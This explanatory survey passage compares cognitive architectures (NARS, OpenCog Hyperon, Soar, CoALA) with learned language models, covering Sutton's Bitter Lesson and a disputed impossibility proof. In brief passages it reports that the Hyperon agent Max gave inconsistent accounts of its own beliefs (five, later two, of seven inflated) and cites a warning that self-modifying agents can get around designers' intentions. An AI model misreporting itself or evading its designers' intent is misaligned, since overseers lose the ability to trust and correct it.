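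Wang's principle is that a mind never has enough knowledge or enough time. Its processing power and storage are limited, new information can contradict its beliefs at any moment, and it must solve problems in limited time. He considers intelligence the ability to adapt under these conditions, which people also face. *Selected Papers of Pei Wang* lists a 1996 paper on how his system, NARS, can reproduce some of the "heuristics and biases" that psychologists find in human reasoning. If NARS makes the same mistakes as people without having been fitted to human behavior, the mistakes may come from the shortage of knowledge and time rather than from anything specific to the human brain.

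Goertzel long defined general intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. People are only moderately good at this. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) call the human level a somewhat arbitrary waypoint. Their design borrows a good deal from cognitive science but does not try to reproduce the human mind in detail.

ACT-R's builders can check their design against human reaction times and errors. Wang and Goertzel have mostly given up that check because they aren't copying human intelligence, so the case for their designs rests on the reasoning behind them and on what the systems can do.

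### Truth as a record of evidence

NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System) has no axioms about the world, meaning no statements that it treats as permanently true. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) explains NARS's logic by starting from an ideal case, in which a system has a finite set of statements, everything that follows from them is true and everything else is false. Wang's Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) adapts this to a system that is still learning. Any belief may change, and its truth value records how well experience supports it.

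Temple University's *NARS as an AGI*, a set of Wang's course notes, uses the statement "ravens are black". A black raven is positive evidence, a white raven is negative evidence, and anything that isn't a raven is irrelevant. If w+ is the amount of positive evidence and w is the total, the truth value consists of a frequency f and a confidence c:

f = w+ / w

c = w / (w + k)

The constant k sets how much future evidence the system considers when estimating how far a belief might shift. Confidence never reaches 1. With k = 1, it is 0.5 after one observation and 0.99 after 100.

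Suppose a delivery robot found a certain door unlocked on 3 of 4 mornings, and another robot found it unlocked on 6 of 6 other mornings. NARS merges the two beliefs by adding up their evidence. The last column of the table shows what the frequency could be after one more observation.

| Evidence | Unlocked | Frequency | Confidence | After one more morning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The robot's own | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
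| The other robot's | 6 of 6 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 to 1 |
| Merged | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

The merged belief is more confident than either original because it combines their evidence, and the range in the last column narrows as confidence grows. Frequency alone is not enough for this calculation, since 0.75 could come from 4 mornings or 400.

Adding evidence is correct only if it is independent. If the other robot had only passed on the first robot's 4 observations, adding them again would raise the confidence from 0.80 to 0.89 without any new observation of the door. According to SingularityNET, the organisation that Goertzel founded to develop AGI, NAL's revision rule therefore merges beliefs only when their evidence is independent, and otherwise keeps the more confident one.

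Temple University's *Measurements of Uncertainty*, also from Wang's teaching, explains that high confidence means new evidence will change a belief less, not that the belief is close to the truth. A robot that visits only on weekdays could become very confident about the door and still be wrong every Sunday.

NARS also combines beliefs that share a term. Suppose it has the beliefs that ravens are birds and that ravens are black, each with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. By induction, it can infer that birds are black, with ravens as the only case. Because the premises are uncertain, that case counts as only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of an observation, so the conclusion has a confidence of 0.81/1.81, or about 0.45. If NARS then learns, with the same confidence as the first premises, that doves are birds and are not black, it infers that birds are not black, again with a confidence of about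 0.45. Merging the two conclusions gives a frequency of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.62. NARS can thus generalise from very little evidence and easily revise the result when it receives more.

### The dispute over prior probabilities

Many researchers would handle this with probability theory. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and updates it as evidence arrives. Wang objects that a system with insufficient knowledge has no basis for choosing the priors, and that Bayesianism lacks a general rule for revising beliefs.

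A Bayesian can reply that NARS has a prior too. NARS chooses between competing beliefs by computing an "expectation", c × (f − 0.5) + 0.5. A route that worked on its only trial scores 0.75 and one that worked 90 times out of 100 scores about 0.90, so NARS sensibly chooses the better-tested route. The formula can be rewritten as (w+ + k/2) / (w + k), which is the estimate a Bayesian gets by starting with k imaginary observations, half of them positive. Wang could answer that k sets only how far ahead the system looks and contains no information about doors or ravens. Still, the value of k affects which route the robot takes, and the logic does not determine that value.

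Goertzel's group has its own logic, Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), which also gives each statement two numbers but uses background probabilities, such as the proportion of animals that are birds. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024) compares the two logics, which often produce similar values for the product of the two numbers when the background probabilities are highly uncertain. The choice of logic should therefore matter most for a system that already has good statistics about its world.

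### Sharing out limited time

NARS can combine any two related beliefs, so it never runs out of things to infer and needs a way to choose. *Neurosymbolic hybrid approach to driver collision warning* (Yun, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes its memory as a "bag" of concepts, each with a priority. NARS repeatedly picks a concept from the bag, takes a small step of reasoning with the beliefs stored there, adjusts the concept's priority and puts it back. Priorities fade with time and rise when a concept proves useful or new input concerns it. When the bag is full, the lowest-priority concepts drop out, which is how NARS forgets.

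If NARS is working on a question about a smoke alarm that has nine times the priority of a question about a crossword, it spends roughly nine steps on the smoke alarm for every one it spends on the crossword. It has no set procedure for either question and no point at which it must stop. It gives the best answer found so far and may replace it later. The same question can therefore get a different answer when NARS has more other work to do. This is also true of people, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants a guarantee.

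Wang treats emotion as part of the same system. NARS evaluates how well events satisfy its goals and uses the result to help direct its processing.

Wang finished his dissertation on NARS in 1995, and its logic, NAL, has grown since. *DriftScript* (2026) describes nine levels, from simple statements about categories through if-then rules, time and goals to self-monitoring. The goal level is still unsettled, since *Anti-Goal Reasoning* analyses a paradox in how NAL reasons about goals and proposes an extension to deal with it.

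### Hyperon: many methods on one store

Wang built NARS around one logic, whereas Goertzel expects a general mind to need many methods. As a teenager, Goertzel thought it absurd to write all the knowledge a mind needs by hand, a problem that later troubled Soar. In the late 1990s, his company's Webmind system tried to spread a large population of pattern-recognising programs across the internet, but the technology of the time was not good enough. Its successor, Novamente, on which Wang also worked, organised its many methods around a single store of knowledge. In 2008 the team released much of Novamente as the open-source software OpenCog. OpenCog proved hard to use and scale up, so around 2020 its developers began to consider rebuilding it almost from scratch, which led to OpenCog Hyperon.

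Hyperon stores information in the Atomspace, a network of nodes and links. In an ordinary network, a link joins two nodes, as in "keys – on – hook". In the Atomspace, a link can also point to another link, so the system can represent "Ann believes that the keys are on the hook" by connecting Ann to the whole statement. This kind of network is called a metagraph.

Programs for Hyperon use a new language, MeTTa, whose basic operation is to search the store for a pattern. Here is a small example:

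```
(Ann owns a bicycle)
(Ben owns a car)
! (match &self ($x owns a car) (ask $x for a lift))
```

The first two lines add facts to the store. The third searches the store (`&self`) for facts that fit "$x owns a car", where `$x` can stand for anything, and puts what it finds into the second pattern. The result is `(ask Ben for a lift)`.

Hyperon has its own programming language, MeTTa, although Goertzel had long thought AGI researchers should resist the temptation to invent one. Alexey Potapov, one of MeTTa's main developers, explains that if the reasoning rules were written in an ordinary language such as Python, the system could run them but not reason about them. MeTTa programs are stored in the Atomspace with the facts, so other MeTTa programs can inspect and rewrite them. A Hyperon agent could in principle improve its own methods of inference, whereas chunking in Soar adds new rules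 but does not change the decision cycle.

Several methods can work on the Atomspace:

- PLN draws uncertain conclusions from uncertain statements.
- MOSES evolves small programs by making variants, keeping the best and varying them again.
- Pattern mining looks for structures that keep recurring.
- MeTTa-Motto, which the Hyperon forum describes alongside a MeTTa version of NARS, connects large language models.

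Hyperon allocates attention with an inherited method called ECAN, which gives each item in the store an amount of artificial currency representing its current importance. Items earn currency by helping to achieve the system's goals, pass some to linked items, and pay rent while they stay in focus. A second currency represents long-term value and helps determine what the system keeps in memory. In ECAN, more attention for one item largely means less for others, whereas NARS can raise one concept's priority without lowering another's.

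An earlier design by Goertzel and two colleagues combined ideas from his own work with parts of LIDA, MicroPsi and other architectures. The creators of the Common Model contrasted this design, which aimed for completeness, with their own search for common ground. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) repeats that contrast. The combined parts have to work together, and Goertzel's theory of how they will do so is cognitive synergy.

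### Cognitive synergy

Cognitive synergy is the claim that different methods working on the same store get one another out of dead ends. Goertzel (2017) defines it in terms of "stuckness" in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, where two processes are synergetic if each can help the other when it gets stuck. When Soar reaches an impasse, it runs more of the same decision cycle, whereas Hyperon would translate the problem into a form that a different method can handle.

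Suppose a household robot has to find a cup. PLN gets stuck because the cup could be in any of 200 places and the known facts don't make any of them more likely. Pattern mining searches the robot's memories and finds that cups usually end up near whoever last made tea. PLN can now reason that Ann made tea and works in the study, so the cup may be there, and ECAN raises the importance of everything connected with the study. Pattern mining alone would also have failed, because no stored pattern is about today's cup.

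Goertzel expresses the idea mathematically as an inequality that compares how much computation different routes to a solution require. As a rough example with invented numbers, PLN might need 1,000 steps to solve a problem alone. If translating the problem for another method takes 50 steps, solving it there takes 200 and translating the answer back takes 50, the detour takes 300 steps and synergy saves 700. If translation took 500 steps each way, the detour would take 1,200 steps, and the robot would do better to continue with PLN.

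The 2017 paper is a formal proposal without measurements. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, an essay from the week after the 2026 AGI conference, Goertzel admits that his team still lacks the battery of tasks it would need to judge its additions. He also accepts that the mechanisms of PRIMUS, the architecture that now guides the work, "might fail to synergize".

The essay gives a good account of what would count as evidence. To test methods X and Y, the team would run the system with neither, with each alone and with both. Suppose the scores are 40 with neither, 46 with X and 44 with Y. If the gains add up, the score with both should be 50. A score of 58 would show synergy, and a score of 47 would mean that the methods interfere with each other. Each run has to get the same computing time, because two methods together may do better just by running longer. Goertzel also wants the gain to hold on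 new versions of the tasks, and he would not count a module's activity or a single impressive demonstration as evidence.

Testing every combination of three methods takes only 8 versions of the system, but 20 methods would take more than a million. Goertzel suspects that some abilities may appear only when all the parts are present, so 20 mechanisms might do what no 19 of them can. On its own, that idea would make the theory impossible to refute, since any failure could be blamed on a missing part. He avoids this by claiming that a good component should still clearly improve some measures when added by itself. The claim is reasonable and testable, but his group has not yet run the tests.

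### What had run by 2026

NARS is a working program with a modest record of applications. Wang lists studies that applied its logic to medical diagnosis in 2011 and to treating heart disease in 2015. In 2020, a project with the network company Cisco combined NARS with deep learning to detect unusual events in a city. Latapie, Kilic and colleagues (2021) also worked with Cisco. In *A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice*, they used OpenNARS, an open-source version, for what they believed was its first real-time visual reasoning task. In a collision-warning project that involved NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Yun and colleagues gave NARS the type, position, speed and direction of nearby vehicles and had it produce alerts for emergency workers.

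In the Cisco and NASA projects, NARS was one part of a larger system, and people supplied some of the background knowledge. The projects' success shows that NARS can do useful work in real time, but gives little indication of how well a simpler reasoner would have done in its place.

*From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) presents a benchmark for translating reasoning problems from ordinary language into Narsese, the formal language of NARS, and running them in a practical version of the system. The benchmark includes only problems that NARS answered correctly using its creators' translations. This makes it a good test of translators, since every problem has a translation that works, but it cannot show how often NARS reasons correctly.

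The first Hyperon software that outsiders could easily try came out in 2025 and 2026. The ASI Alliance, which includes SingularityNET, released an early "Alpha 1" version in Lisbon in November 2025. The alliance called the new Atomspace and MeTTa extremely fast but gave no figures, and it left denser computations to later modules.

According to SingularityNET, one of the first Hyperon agents, Max, has worked alongside about 60 AGI researchers since February 2026, and another, Oma, has been active in an open online community of more than 8,000 people since April. Max runs on OmegaClaw, whose control loop is about 200 lines of MeTTa, according to *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, a guide from another Alliance member. A large language model runs the conversation and decides when to use NAL or PLN for reasoning, so the same agent can use both Wang's logic and Goertzel's.

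In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes discussing with Max a paper on honesty that Goertzel had produced with the help of several language models. Max objected that the paper assumed an agent could detect its own inconsistencies, and cited an earlier incident in which a colleague had challenged seven of Max's beliefs about itself. Goertzel agreed and added a theorem. He presents the exchange as a system relating abstract mathematics to its own workings.

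The objection was a good one, but the evidence for it is shaky. In its early messages, Max reported that the colleague's challenge exposed five inflated beliefs out of seven, but in a later message it reported two. Goertzel uses both figures without noting the difference. Max also wrote software to check its beliefs for contradictions, but said the software was not yet running in its main loop. Language models can find holes in a mathematical paper without a symbolic memory, so the exchange doesn't show what Hyperon contributed. Goertzel calls the Hyperon layer "thin but real", and his evidence that it helps is mainly his impression from talking to the agent.

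The more ambitious parts are still plans. When Goertzel wrote about Max, he said it lacked sophisticated control of inference, the ability to create new concepts, and a trained connection between the language model's internal activity and the Atomspace. No published demonstration shows an agent using all the methods that synergy is supposed to unite.

### Few results on shared tests

The strongest criticism of both projects is that they have reported very few results on tests also used on other systems. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) records that by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles with no instructions, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Neither Wang's list of papers nor Goertzel's 2026 essays include a comparable score for NARS or Hyperon.

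A small team with unusual methods can take such tests. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger describe a system they built without a neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the series, for far less than a cent per puzzle. The score is low, but other researchers can use it to compare the approach with others.

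Wang answers that an AGI project can be evaluated on its theory as well as by empirical tests. He asks that a theory of AGI be correct, concrete and compact. A test score measures skill at particular problems, whereas NARS is a theory of how to cope when knowledge and time are short. Goertzel answers that people "hack" benchmarks by tuning systems to raise a score without making them more general. He wants systems judged on a profile of many abilities, with the weakest counting at least as much as the average.

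These are fair objections to relying on a single score, but they do not justify having almost no scores. Wang's own premise suggests a test that would suit NARS. Researchers could give NARS and several competing systems the same limited computing power and the same stream of incomplete, contradictory information. They could then interrupt the systems at unpredictable moments and compare their answers. If NARS did not do well, that would cast serious doubt on its theory.

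Goertzel has begun to design something similar for Hyperon. His plan covers ten kinds of environment, including mazes, a simulated robot garden, software repair and mathematical proof. The suite would test agents on hidden new problems and compare them with narrow programs built for each task. When he wrote his essay, the suite existed as specifications, and he expected Hyperon agents to build much of it. His group would then be creating both the agents and their tests, so other researchers would need to run the tests too before a good result could carry much weight.

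## The case for learning the structure instead of designing it

NARS and Hyperon do not copy the human mind, but people still designed them part by part. Other researchers would leave most of that work to training. The best-known argument for doing so is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He claims that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have far outperformed methods that build in human insight.

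### Sutton's argument

Sutton describes a recurring pattern:

1. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program.
2. The program improves, which pleases the researchers.
3. Progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge starts to get in the way.
4. Somebody makes a breakthrough by using search or learning on a much larger scale.

He attributes the pattern to the falling cost of computing. Available computing power hardly changes during a single project, so adding knowledge looks like the only way to improve, but over a slightly longer period computing power grows enormously. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hand-written program scores 70 and gains nothing from faster computers, while a learning program scores 50 and gains 5 points each time computing power doubles. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the hand-written program leads for six years. A researcher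 on a four-year project would have good reason to prefer it, even though the learning program would catch up two years after the project ended and then pull ahead.

Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Early vision researchers wrote programs to look for edges and simple shapes. Neural networks that learned what to look for later replaced those programs.

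Each of these examples has a clear measure of success, and programs could practise in bulk, either by playing themselves or by using large collections of recordings and images. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that scaling up keeps working best on problems that resemble search and learning, but asks how far that set of problems extends. General intelligence has no single score to improve. Language models partly get round this, because predicting the next word is easy to score and the internet supplies plenty of text to practise on.

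### Applying the lesson to cognitive architectures

Sutton concludes that designers who copy their own idea of how people think will lose in the long run. He would build in only general methods that let a system discover even simple ideas about space, objects and other agents for itself. On this view, EMA's list of appraisals, MicroPsi's list of needs and TacAir-Soar's 8,000 rules are all mistakes.

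Soar and ACT-R can reasonably be defended on the grounds that their fixed mechanisms contain no knowledge of chess or cooking, only memories, a decision process and ways of learning, which sounds like what Sutton wants to keep. More computing power would let a Soar agent search further ahead in its substates, but it would not teach TacAir-Soar to cook, because chunking only condenses reasoning that the agent can already do. Large neural networks, by contrast, keep learning more as they get more data and computing power.

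Paul Rosenbloom, one of Soar's creators, largely concedes the point about breadth. His *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories* (2025) notes that people write much of the knowledge in cognitive architectures by hand, whereas language models learn theirs from large amounts of data and can answer a far wider range of questions. He sees no reason in principle why a cognitive architecture could not match them, but says none does at present unless it includes something like a language model. He also sees a drawback in trained models, because their knowledge consists of masses of numbers that nobody can easily explain. He suspects that this contributes to their tendency to produce false statements.

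### What trained models had done by late 2026

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture about a puzzle with switches. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The task is to find a setting that satisfies every rule or show that none exists. Ten switches allow about 1,000 settings, and a few hundred allow more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe.

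The shortcuts researchers had found still took time that grew exponentially with the number of switches. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that every method would have this limit. OpenAI's model found a method whose running time does not grow exponentially, and the proof-checking software Lean verified the result. According to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a report for *China Science Daily*, Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable and worked with Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT on a clearer one before the release. AI companies' systems have also solved hundreds of other mathematical problems, according to the same report.

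Trained models have also done well on problems that come without instructions, as GPT-6 Astra did on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. No hand-built architecture has a comparable record in either area.

### Brooks on where the human design went

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that people still design AI systems but have moved their effort elsewhere. His main example is the convolutional network, then the standard tool for labelling images. Its designers built in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. A network that had to learn this for itself would need far more computation.

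Brooks also gives an example of what goes wrong when designers leave something out. Pieces of tape on a stop sign caused one network to classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People do not make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can judge colour in different lighting. Engineers could fix the network with a larger set of labelled pictures, but Brooks objects that choosing and labelling the pictures is another way of building in knowledge. Engineers also choose the network's structure and how it trains.

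Sutton's essay allows for some built-in structure, since it acknowledges that modern vision networks use convolution. He and Brooks therefore disagree about how much structure to build in and what kind. A rule about stop signs helps only with stop signs, while the assumption behind convolution helps with almost every photograph. Sutton's argument is convincing against narrow rules but much less so against general assumptions.

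Brooks also objected that a self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts for its computers while a human brain runs on 20, and he called a future in which only very large companies could afford to train networks unsustainable. Those companies have kept paying for larger models. He also complained that a network may need millions of examples to learn what people can learn from a handful, and this objection has held up better. *The New Associationism* (2026), which defends AI as a model of human learning, also accepts that AI systems train on vastly more data than any person encounters. It bases its case on the similarity of the tasks, such as using language, playing chess and recognising new objects.

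### Sutton's doubts about language models

Sutton himself does not think language models are the right path. In 2019 he wrote that AI agents should be able to discover things as people do, rather than contain what people have discovered. A language model starts from an enormous record of such discoveries. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that such a model learns to predict what a person would say instead of what will happen in the world, and that it has no real goal to judge its actions by. He wants agents that act, observe the results and keep learning for as long as they run. He expects the bitter lesson to repeat itself, with these agents overtaking language models.

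Developers already partly do this when they train language models further on problems with checkable answers. If a proof checker rejects a proof or a program fails its tests, the model gets a signal that does not depend on what people have written. Sutton's objection is stronger where no such check exists, as in judging whether a remark comforted a friend.

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, has a related doubt. In a March interview, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), she said that dealing with novelty requires models of how the world works, and that she did not think language models had this capacity yet. The refutation of ETH seven months later is hard to reconcile with a general inability to handle novelty, since nobody had published an answer for the model to copy. But mathematics has fixed rules, so success there is weaker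 evidence about how a model would cope in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### A proof that learning is infeasible

Some critics think the whole project is hopeless. According to van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, a mathematical proof shows that nobody can feasibly create humanlike or human-level cognition by learning from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under better conditions than any real one:

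- Human cognition is a form of computation, so some program that behaves like a person exists.
- Ingenia can sample error-free examples of situations paired with human behaviour.
- Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- The finished program must fit within a size limit, K.
- The method only has to succeed some of the time, and the program only has to beat chance slightly.

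Let B be the set of possible behaviours, Bₛ the ones a person might show in situation s, and n the length of the situation's description. The program A must satisfy

Pr[A(s) is in Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

The margin over chance, ε(n), can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n, the number of bits needed to describe a situation. Suppose n is 100 and people might show 50 out of 1,000 possible behaviours. Choosing at random would succeed 5% of the time, so with a margin of 1/n the program needs to succeed only 6% of the time.

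The proof connects Ingenia's task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a collection of bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The problem is to determine which is true.

If Ingenia had a fast learning method, it would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance. She could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour, run the method several times and test the resulting programs on new strings. If the best program clearly beat chance, a perfect one must exist. But van Rooij and colleagues use a result from Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) to show that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. A fast method would give fast methods for a huge class of problems, including the switch puzzle, that almost all computer scientists believe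 have none. If they are right, Ingenia cannot have a fast learning method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human only until somebody tests it rigorously. This conclusion applies to designed cognitive architectures too, because the argument lets the builder use any method. Van Rooij and colleagues also reject the older idea, which they trace to Herbert Simon and his contemporaries, that researchers can explain the mind by building one.

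### The flaw in the proof

The proof's weak point is that it treats arbitrary labelled strings as if they were human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that a method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on these strings. The proof works only if Ingenia's method must learn every pattern that a computer can efficiently generate, including the output of cryptographic functions, which scramble their input so that nobody can work backwards from the result. Human behaviour is much more orderly. A person's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess.

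Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would rule out tasks that computers already do well. Replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard image collection, leaves the mathematics unchanged, yet networks learned to label those photographs years ago. The proof would also rule out learning to distinguish dark pictures from bright ones. Similarly, the switch puzzle is hard in general but easy if every rule involves only two switches.

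Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that people with pen and paper can carry out any computation, so human behaviour might include patterns as hard as any others. Guerzhoy doubts that people can execute arbitrary algorithms in their heads. If they write down the intermediate steps, those steps can go into the training data and make learning easier. The impossibility of learning to predict messages in a secret code is also little evidence about whether a machine could learn to hold a conversation. His criticism succeeds, and the theorem establishes nothing about human data in particular. He acknowledges that he has not proved that learning humanlike cognition is feasible.

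However, his reply only partly supports Sutton. It relies on a method's ability to learn a difficult pattern if its built-in assumptions suit the problem, as convolution suits photographs. Nobody has shown which assumptions suit general intelligence, or whether people would have to supply them.

### What the refutation of ETH changes

The theorem also assumes that no fast algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can solve NP-hard problems. This is close to the claim that P does not equal NP, where P is the class of problems that computers can solve quickly and NP is the class whose answers they can check quickly. ETH made a stronger claim about how slow the algorithms must be, so it can be false while P still differs from NP. The refutation of ETH does not establish that P equals NP (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*), so the theorem still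 has support from complexity theory.

The refutation does weaken the support for some of the language around the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues say that learning would take an "astronomical" amount of resources and that AI systems will be wrong in "exponentially many situations". An NP-hardness proof alone does not show that a problem takes exponential time, and researchers can no longer use ETH to show it. But a method can take less than exponential time and still be infeasible. One that took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps, for instance, would need about 7 × 10³⁰ steps for a problem of size 1,024.

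OpenAI's own algorithm has no practical use either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every setting of the variables unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables or clauses, far more than any computer could store.

Worst-case results like these are a poor guide to what AI can do in practice. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes a world in which AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits people expected from P equalling NP, while codes remain unbroken and the formal question is still open.

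### Learning after training

Even if training can produce the necessary structure, it usually stops before anyone uses the model. Rosie can learn a game from one lesson and remember it. A language model can also learn a game during a conversation, but its weights do not change, so it loses the lesson once it no longer has the text. Rosenbloom lists this lack of continuous learning as a gap in the basic design of language models, and notes that cognitive architectures learn a little at a time as they work.

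Developers cannot simply leave training switched on, because the same weights serve many purposes and adjusting them for a new task can damage older skills. They also need a way to choose which of the model's experiences to train on, since users may be mistaken or may deliberately mislead it. Soar avoids some of these problems by adding separate rules, although its agents can learn wrong rules too.

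Sutton would look for a learning method that lets an agent keep changing without losing what it knows. Such a method would remove one of the clearest advantages that designed architectures still have. It is quicker to leave the weights unchanged and store new knowledge outside the model, but then somebody has to design the memory and decide what goes into it.

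## Language models inside designed architectures

Researchers who want to combine language models with cognitive architectures expect each to supply what the other lacks. A language model has the broad knowledge of the world that Soar agents never acquired, but it has no goals that outlast a conversation and may handle the same request differently on two occasions. A cognitive architecture can supply standing goals, a fixed control procedure and lasting memory.

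Designers disagree about whether the language model or the surrounding architecture should control the system. In a language agent, the model makes most of the decisions, and ordinary code around it provides memory and tools. In other systems, the cognitive architecture Soar stays in control and queries the model when its own rules are insufficient.

### What each side lends the other

Ron Sun, who created CLARION, argues in *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (2024) that language models resemble CLARION's implicit level and would be more reliable within an architecture that also has an explicit level. He also thinks the older architectures need an overhaul to take account of progress in machine learning.

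Laird's group starts with a cognitive architecture and adds language models to it. Kirk, Wray and Laird, in *Exploiting Language Models as a Source of Knowledge for Cognitive Agents*, use the model as a store of knowledge about tasks. In *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models*, Wray, Kirk and Laird (2024) had a model translate plain-language problem descriptions into a form that a reasoning system can work on, which a person usually has to do. Laird, Wray and colleagues, in *Proposal for Cognitive Architecture and Transformer Integration*, suggest putting a transformer, the type of network behind language models, inside Soar and training it continuously on the agent's own experience. That might give Soar the gradual learning it lacks, but it is only a proposal.

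The same group also argues that older architectures can predict what language agents will need. Research groups with different theories kept arriving at similar designs for memory and control. If today's agents lack one of these recurring patterns, that may explain a weakness.

*Enabling High-Level Machine Reasoning with Cognitive Neuro-Symbolic Systems* (2023) gives two reasons for putting the architecture in charge: people can inspect how it works, and its design copies stable mechanisms of human thought, whereas a language model only produces humanlike language. The first reason is good but somewhat weaker in a combined system, because people can read a rule that came from a language model but can't inspect the model's grounds for it. The second matters only if resembling people makes a system more general.

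### CoALA, a vocabulary for language agents

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposes CoALA, which is a conceptual framework for comparing and designing language agents rather than a program. CoALA is the best-known attempt to describe these agents in the terms of cognitive architectures.

"Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents" compares language models to production systems, which began as rules for rewriting strings of symbols. A language model also extends a string. Given text X, it can produce X followed by any of many possible continuations Y, each with its own probability. The model therefore behaves like an enormous set of production rules that nobody wrote by hand and nobody can read. Soar needs preferences to choose between its rules, and an agent built on a language model also needs a control mechanism.

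CoALA divides an agent's memory into the usual four stores. Sumers and colleagues illustrate it with a shop assistant that helps customers find things:

| Memory | What it holds for the shop assistant | Can the agent change it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working | The conversation so far and the current goal | Yes, constantly |
| Episodic | Each customer's past purchases and conversations | Yes |
| Semantic | The items for sale | No |
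| Procedural | The agent's code and the model's weights | No |

The agent's external actions affect the world, as when the assistant answers a customer. Its internal actions are retrieval, which copies information from long-term memory into working memory; reasoning, in which the model processes the contents of working memory; and learning, which writes to long-term memory. In each decision cycle, the agent uses retrieval and reasoning to propose actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out.

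Suppose a customer asks for a coat like the last one, but warmer:

1. The request goes into working memory.
2. The agent searches episodic memory. It finds a green waterproof coat in medium, and a long coat that the customer returned because it caught in a bicycle wheel.
3. The code combines the request and these memories into a prompt. The model replies that the customer wants something waterproof, insulated, medium and short. The code turns the reply into search terms.
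4. A search of semantic memory returns four coats.
5. The model checks each coat against the request and rejects one that is only showerproof.
6. The agent shows the customer the other three, which is its first external action.
7. The customer says they are too expensive, and the cycle starts again with a price limit in working memory.
8. When the conversation ends, the model summarises it and the code saves the summary in episodic memory.

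The next time this customer visits, the agent will know about the price limit although the model's weights have not changed.

In Soar, by contrast, the agent would reach an impasse if its rules didn't settle which coat to show, and could use that impasse to detect that it lacked the knowledge to decide. A language model can nearly always produce some answer, so the agent's designer has to add a separate way to detect when the answer is a guess.

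Sumers and colleagues advise designers to write little code and to use it for general procedures such as searching through alternatives. Code is readable but often fails in situations its author did not foresee. They also warn that letting an agent rewrite its own procedures is much riskier than letting it save facts, because the agent can introduce bugs or get around its designers' intentions. Voyager, a system in their survey that plays the video game Minecraft, does write new procedures, within limits. It writes small programs for jobs such as making a stone sword and adds the ones that work to a library, where later programs can call them. Versions of Voyager without the library did worse.

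Nearly any agent fits CoALA's vocabulary, including SayCan, a kitchen robot that chooses among 551 fixed skills by scoring them and has no memory of past events. This breadth makes the framework useful for comparing designs. But unlike ACT-R, which predicts how long recall takes, CoALA makes no predictions that an experiment could refute.

### A Soar robot that checks the model's answers

The systems that leave Soar in control are easier to test. *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2022) describes a Soar agent for a simulated office robot that learns a new task in one go, using human instruction, its own planning and a language model. *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2024) adds STARS, a method for checking the language model's output.

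Like Rosie, the robot originally asked a person for the goal whenever it met an object it did not know how to deal with. With STARS, it asks the model first. Suppose it is tidying a kitchen and finds a mug in the dish rack:

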